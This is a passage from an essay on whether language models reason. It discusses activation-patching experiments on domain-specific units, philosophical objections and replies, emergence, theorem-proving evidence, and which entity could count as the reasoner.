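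Dallas and August are single examples. Han and colleagues tested six models, with between 24 and 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks to find out whether different kinds of reasoning depend on different units. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, which correspond to largely separate networks in the human brain.

Each task's list contained the 0.1% of units with the highest attribution, between 1,311 and 2,523 units depending on the model. Overlap, the number of units two tasks share divided by the number that appear in either list, averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With 2,000 units per task, that would mean about 460 and 120 shared units. Two formal tasks therefore share many more units than a formal task and a social one, but the models don't have one fixed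 set of units for all formal reasoning.

The researchers then used the top units from one task to disrupt another. While a model worked on a problem, they replaced those units' activity with their activity on a slightly different problem that had a different answer. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

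| Domain of the altered units | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The separation also depends on how many units one counts. In one model, altering the top 5% of units lowered performance by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points across domains, so the specialisation is strongest among the most influential units.

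The overlap between units matched the four domains much better than several measures of similarity between the questions did, which is evidence against the explanation that tasks in one domain simply use similar words. In GPT-2, a small older model that captures the meanings of many of the words but fails the reasoning tasks, the overlap separated language from the other domains but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning.

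In an example with a larger set of units, the researchers asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top language units to zero, the model made grammatical mistakes but still got the physics right. Zeroing the top physical-reasoning units instead led it to write grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions, such as that the heated band would return more closely to its original length.

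The size of the main effect depends on the method. For formal reasoning in one model, giving units their values from the other problem lowered the score by 32.9 points, while giving them their average values lowered it by 8.0 points and setting them to zero lowered it by 6.2. Han and colleagues explain that values from another problem are "actively misleading". Suppose a model is adding 86 and 15, and the altered units carry information from 86 + 16. The model may answer 102 because it has correctly added the wrong numbers. A large drop therefore shows that the units influence the answer, but some of them may only carry the numbers to the units that add them.

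### Controlling a step and performing it

In the ten-unit adding device, the right-hand Carry unit only signals whether one column adds up to more than nine. Yet without it, the device gets nearly half of its previously correct sums wrong, and forcing it to stay on would make more than half wrong. A unit can therefore be necessary for thousands of correct answers, or be enough to change them, without doing the addition.

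To perform a step, rather than only influence its result, part of a network must receive the step's inputs, produce the right result for many different inputs, and pass that result on to later steps. The 28 adding units come close to meeting this standard as a group. They add many different pairs of numbers, and later layers use the sum to name a month or an hour. But they still depend on earlier layers to turn "August" into 8.

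The "say a capital" unit doesn't meet the standard, because it does much the same thing whichever state the question is about. A unit for Texas comes closer. It may become active for Dallas, Houston and other places in the state, and later units use its activity to arrive at Austin. But it doesn't help with Oakland, which requires the model's representation of California. Many such units together find the state for any city the model knows and combine that state with the request for a capital. How much of this counts as reasoning is a question about the whole model, but none of these experiments found a single unit that carried out the inference from Dallas to Austin.

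## Whether artificial networks can be said to reason

When a language model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers can follow its activity from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Many people would still deny that the model reasons, arguing that it only multiplies numbers or predicts the next token.

### Only multiplying, only predicting

A language model generates text one token at a time. Given the words "It is Sunday and the baker closes on Sundays, so the shop is", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.9 to "shut" and 0.02 to "open". A program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

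In its barest form, the argument against machine reasoning is this:

1. A language model only multiplies and adds numbers.
2. Multiplying and adding numbers is not reasoning.
3. So a language model does not reason.

The same argument would show that the woman on her way to the baker's doesn't reason. Her neurons only let charged atoms through their membranes and pass chemicals to one another, and neither is reasoning. Bennett and Hacker deny that her brain reasons, but even they accept that she does. Both arguments commit the fallacy of composition. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call this the "Just an X" fallacy and compare it to saying that a hundred-dollar bill has no value because it is just dyed linen and cotton.

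The first premise is also false as it stands. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, points out that if every layer of a network only added up weighted inputs, all the layers could merge into one. Such a network could not work out when the seaside baker is shut, which is on winter Sundays and summer weekdays. Let S be 1 on Sundays and M be 1 in summer, and let both be 0 otherwise. The network's output is aS + bM + c for some numbers a, b and c, however many layers it has. Suppose the output should be 1 when the baker is shut and 0 when he is open. Then c must be 0 to get winter weekdays right, and a and b must both be 1 to get winter Sundays and summer weekdays right. The output on summer Sundays is then 2, when it should be 0. Real networks avoid this problem because their units also respond in ways that are not proportional to their input, such as giving no output below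 a threshold.

"Predicts the next token" is more accurate, but it describes the model's task, not its method. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) notes that continuing "2 + 2 =" is a task in arithmetic, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is one in logic. A model could complete the second sentence by applying a rule or by recalling a famous example, and either would count as predicting the next token. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) adds that a simple goal can produce complicated methods. Evolution favours whatever survives and reproduces, and it has produced animals that defend territories and form friendships.

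A more careful sceptic can say that prediction already explains what a model does, so there is no need to suppose that it reasons. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the two explanations compete and prediction is the better one. An explanation in terms of neurons does not normally compete with one in terms of beliefs. The exclusion argument implies that it does, but that argument applies to people as much as to machines. Prediction is also an uninformative explanation, because we can't infer from the fact that a model produces likely tokens whether it will cope with a florist who closes on the first Monday of the month. The hypothesis that it can apply closing rules implies that it should, and a test could prove that hypothesis wrong.

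Sceptics can also argue that a model's history rules out some mental capacities. In a 2021 paper that Grzankowski and colleagues discuss, Emily Bender and others argued that a model's fluent text shows no understanding, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Having had a listener may well matter to whether a speaker means anything by her words, but it is less clear why it should matter to whether a system can get from premises to conclusions they support.

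A third kind of sceptic points to models' failures. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is about to operate on his son says, "That boy is my son!" The traditional solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. In both cases, a familiar answer comes too quickly. Such a mistake is good evidence that the model or person did not reason on that occasion, but not that they are unable to reason.

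It can also be hard to tell which ability has failed. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, an older model, could tell that the person would expect chocolate, but it often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. Other researchers found that many such mistakes disappeared when the question stated that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. In those cases, the models could work out what somebody believed but had missed that the popcorn was visible.

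### Definitions that models do not meet

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) argues that what language models compute does not fit standard definitions of reasoning, such as thinking about something logically and systematically. Højer describes a model as a Markov kernel, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens given only the current text. Training adjusts these probabilities to match a collection of writing, and nothing in this process forces the model to follow the rules of logic.

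Højer proposes two measures of how closely a model nevertheless follows logic:

- Rewording a text without changing its logic should change the model's probabilities by no more than a small amount, ε.
- When a conclusion follows from the text by a logical rule, the model should give it a probability of at least 1 − δ.

For a perfectly logical system, δ and ε would both be 0. If a model gives "shut" a probability of 0.9, δ is at least 0.1, and if swapping the premises lowers that probability to 0.6, ε is at least 0.3. Højer thinks that even scores near 0 would show only that the rule is stable. He would prefer to say that models perform "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from data.

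The description as a Markov kernel does not itself support this conclusion. It gives the probability of each output after each input, but not how the system gets from one to the other. The same kind of description would fit a clerk who answered written questions of limited length by working through a logic textbook. People do not respect logic reliably either. If the subjects in the studies that Schechter reports were treated as a single system, its δ would be 0.03 for one valid form of inference and 0.28 for another. A definition that required guaranteed consistency would therefore exclude people too.

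Højer has better grounds for distrusting the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. He cites an experiment in which meaningless steps still improved performance on certain tasks, so the written steps need not be the ones that produce the answer. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats models' reports about themselves as weak evidence. Tracing and altering a model's internal activity is a better test.

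*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) focuses on abduction, inference from an effect to a likely cause, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. If a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thick engine oil and then choose the battery. A mechanic would reach this answer by weighing the evidence, but Floridi and colleagues argue that the model only reproduces the way people write explanations. A model that reads "smoke" predicts the word "fire" rather than inferring that there is a real fire, as a person who sees smoke would. They also argue that models can at best propose explanations, and cannot check those explanations unless someone connects the models to other systems.

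The inability to check is a serious limitation, but a mechanic who gives advice over the telephone can't inspect the car either, and she still reasons. Floridi and colleagues also hold that models have no explicit representation of truth. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment in which researchers trained a simple program to tell true statements from false ones using only the activity in a middle layer of Llama 3 8B. It correctly classified about 94% of new, unambiguous statements. The model's activity therefore contains information about truth, though the experiment doesn't show that the model uses it.

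The Dallas experiment is stronger evidence, because changing the intermediate step inside the model changed the answer to match. Floridi and colleagues could call the whole process statistical, and they already accept that models recombine pieces of knowledge in new ways, but they refuse to call this reasoning. That refusal is hard to justify on the modest reading, which requires only that a process lead from premises to conclusions they support across many cases. They have a better case on the demanding reading, since nobody has shown that a model takes its premises to support its conclusion.

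### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

AI researchers often call an ability "emergent" when it appears suddenly as models get larger. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of adding three-digit numbers, where accuracy rose from 1% to 8% to 80% in models of increasing size. Such a jump may partly reflect the scoring. Suppose that an answer has three digits, that it counts as correct only if all three are right, and that the model is equally likely to get each one right. The accuracy for single digits is then the cube root of the accuracy for whole sums:

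| Weights in the model | Whole sums right | Single digits right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

Doubling the model's size adds about 21 points to the last column, and a further thirteenfold increase adds 50, a fairly steady rise.

Krakauer and colleagues think a property is emergent only if a much shorter description of the system can still predict what it does, so they reject sudden improvement as a test. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and total mass to predict how it flows, without following each molecule. For a language model, the evidence would have to be compressed descriptions that the network itself uses internally. Their best candidate is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board without being shown one. They warn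 that this representation may be just a large collection of rules of thumb, and that there is only weak evidence that the network relies on it.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they take to mean doing more with less. They see no proof of such intelligence in language models. A calculator has many capabilities but no intelligence, because it cannot adapt what it does in one area for use in another. Physicists made this kind of adaptation when they applied the inverse square law to gravity, electricity and sound. Krakauer and colleagues add that a sentence of instruction can reorganise a person's neural activity within minutes, as happened to some of the hippocampal patients who learned a task from an explanation.

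The 28 units that add in Llama 3.1 8B, which researchers described a year later, are the kind of evidence Krakauer and colleagues asked for, and they are good evidence of an emergent capability. The model also reuses these units for several kinds of problem, which is at least a step towards what Krakauer and colleagues call intelligence. But reasoning does not require intelligence in their sense, because someone who solves a problem by a long and clumsy route has still reasoned.

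Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, offers a related test for telling knowledge from memorisation. Choi measures intelligence by

log(number of independent outputs) / length of the system's full description

A system knows a subject if it can correctly answer ever more questions while its description stays the same length. Block's machine, which stores a reply for every conversation, fails this test badly because it would need about 10⁴⁰⁰ entries for conversations of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The adding device with ten units also fails, because it needs five more units for each extra column of digits. A clerk who knows how to carry passes, because the clerk can add numbers of any length with the same few rules and enough paper.

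A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of steps to produce one token. Like the clerk, however, it can write down an intermediate result and read it back when it produces the next. The length of text that the model can take in limits this process, as the supply of paper limits the clerk.

Havlík is more willing to call models' abilities emergent. When a network learns to recognise cats, the ability is spread across its weights and belongs to the whole model, not to any neuron or layer. Havlík compares this to the weather, where simple interactions have effects that are very hard to predict. In one experiment Havlík cites, changing a single weight by about one part in ten billion before training affected the result as much as starting with entirely different weights.

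This supports the view that networks can do things their units can't, but it applies to any ability spread across a network in this way, including ones that aren't reasoning, such as recognising a cat. Sensitivity to small changes isn't evidence of reasoning either, since the weather is also sensitive to small changes and doesn't reason. Havlík also describes biological neurons as simple devices that add up inputs, but the evidence about dendrites contradicts this. The contrast between simple units and a capable whole is therefore clearer in artificial networks than in brains.

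### Behaviour as evidence

Cappelen and Dever think that behaviour alone can show whether an artificial network reasons. They begin by observing that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and therefore has beliefs. Answering is also an action, which requires intentions and goals, and anything that can choose actions to suit its goals and answers to suit questions can reason. They conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". In their view, we don't need to inspect its units to establish this, just as we don't need to inspect one another's neurons.

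But people who meet a stranger already know a great deal about human beings, and have no reason to suspect that the stranger is reciting stored answers. It is reasonable to suspect this of a model until someone has tested it. Block's conversation machine would fit Cappelen and Dever's opening observation as well as ChatGPT does. Grzankowski and colleagues defend a more cautious version, in which a model's apparent beliefs and desires are a reason to ascribe beliefs and desires to it unless contrary evidence turns up. Keller and Eisenmann also do not claim that models understand. They argue that cognition comes in degrees, so a model that fails at some tasks may still have part of an ability.

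Mathematics provides stronger behavioural evidence, because a proof must hold at every step. Keller and Eisenmann report that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, performed at silver-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and that language models reached gold-medal level in 2025. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

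Floridi and colleagues suggest that when models outperform people, they have seen many similar problems along with their solutions. That may partly explain the success here, but the Olympiad sets new problems every year, so a system has to adapt what it has learned rather than repeat a stored proof. Luck is not a plausible explanation either, because even a 20-line proof with only ten options for each line would have 10²⁰ possible versions. Something must have guided the search towards lines that followed from earlier ones, and that comes very close to the modest definition of reasoning.

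Lean, however, checks a proof and not the process that led to it. Each step in the proof depends on rules and earlier results that Lean can identify, so it is clear what supports what. It is a further question whether AlphaProof took the premises to support the conclusion, as Boghossian requires. He ties that condition to responsibility, and it is unclear what it would mean to hold a program responsible for a bad step. People also helped AlphaProof by translating the 2024 Olympiad problems into Lean before it began.

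### Which thing would be the reasoner

The name of a model, such as "Claude", could refer to several things, including the set of weights, a long list of numbers in a file. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) reports Chalmers's argument that people do not talk to the weights, because numbers cannot compute anything until a machine runs them. Similarly, a complete diagram of the woman's neural connections would not work out when the baker opens.

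The computer that runs the weights is not a good candidate either. It may handle parts of many conversations at once, and a conversation can move to another computer without the user noticing. The philosopher Jonathan Birch imagines one step of a conversation taking place in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas. He concludes that the lasting companion a user seems to be talking to is an illusion.

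Chalmers prefers something in between. *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Lehigh University's announcement of his lecture, describes a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, with at least "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, an online post about his view, compares this entity to a shopping cart on Amazon's website. Many computers around the world run the cart, but customers can still put things in it and find them there later.

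Birch answers that a record of a conversation is not enough to make one continuing mind. A patient who sees a different doctor at each appointment does not have the same doctor throughout just because each one reads the last one's notes. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, reply that two copies of a model are much more alike than two doctors. The copies have the same weights and respond to the same text in the same way, like a doctor and an exact duplicate with the same memories. This reply does not apply to services that switch between different models during a conversation.

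Whether a model's runs belong to one continuing thing hardly matters for a short inference. A model can work out in a single run that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. But the conclusion of a long proof depends on results from thousands of earlier runs. If those runs belong to no continuing thing, then no single thing reasoned through the whole proof, even if every step was sound.

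Keeling and Street's own candidate is the character a model presents, such as a helpful assistant. They compare it to a Ruthless Queen and a bard whom two people create together while playing Dungeons & Dragons. In their view, the user and the model jointly sustain the assistant, and its mind is a real pattern in the conversation, like a glider in the Game of Life. Because the pattern is in the conversation, it can continue through a change of model.

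The idea that a character's mind is partly in the user's brain suits personality better than reasoning. If the assistant took on a pirate persona, it would talk differently, but the model would probably use much the same units to get from Dallas to Austin. The idea also oddly implies that a user who only asked for the state capital was part of what worked it out. And when a model works for hours with nobody reading, it is unclear whose brain would hold the other part of the character's mind.

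A group of models might also be the reasoner. Suppose one model proposes steps in a proof, another looks for errors and a third decides what to try next. The group may reach a conclusion that none of its members reached alone. As with a jury, this doesn't rule out reasoning by the members, so both the group and its members may be reasoners. The group could also include a person, such as a mathematician who suggests which approach to try.

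This question is harder for machines than for people. A person's brain cells, their connections, their activity and most of the person's memories are in one skull. In an artificial system, the equivalent parts can be in different places, and engineers can copy or replace each one separately. The best answer may therefore depend on the inference. One run of the model is enough for the Dallas inference, while a long proof requires the whole linked series of runs and anything else that contributed steps.

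### The competing positions applied to machines

On the emergence view, a suitably organised artificial network can reason even though none of its units does. Searle would object that the organisation must also have the causal powers of a brain. A reductionist can accept that such a network reasons but hold that its reasoning consists only of the activity of its units. Dennett's gradualism suggests asking how much a machine reasons and at which tasks, which fits Keller and Eisenmann's view that cognition comes in degrees. Edwards denies that computers can be conscious, but he thinks groups of cells, not single cells, produce answers. He could therefore accept that a computer does what such a group does without feeling anything.

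Bennett and Hacker think it is a mistake to say that a computer thinks, but not a mereological fallacy, because a computer is not part of an animal that does the thinking. They call it "doubly mistaken" to treat the brain as a computer and then say that it thinks. They compare computers to filing cabinets, which store information but remember nothing, and to slide rules, which give the results of calculations although nothing in them calculates.

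Bennett and Hacker's case against thinking machines is weaker than their case against thinking brains. Turning back on the way to a shop is something a whole animal does, not its brain. But a computer, or a robot with a computer inside it, is a whole, so the question is whether it behaves enough like a living human being. A slide rule clearly does not, but a system that proves a theorem, explains the proof, answers objections and corrects its own mistakes meets more of the criteria by which people recognise thought. Bennett and Hacker could insist that these criteria apply only to living creatures, but they would need an argument that did not depend on the difference between wholes and parts.

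Whether such a system would be conscious is a separate question. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels of description that might determine whether a system is conscious: its behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, the organisation of a living body, and the interaction between a body and its surroundings. In the paper's illustrative assessments, the probability that current language models can be conscious runs from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how much weight each level gets and how one reads the evidence. The paper stresses that these figures show how much the answer depends on assumptions and do not estimate the true range. Models' statements about their own feelings are poor evidence, since the models learned from text full of human descriptions of feelings. The modest definition of reasoning concerns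 only how a system gets from premises to conclusions, so a model could meet it whichever level matters for consciousness.
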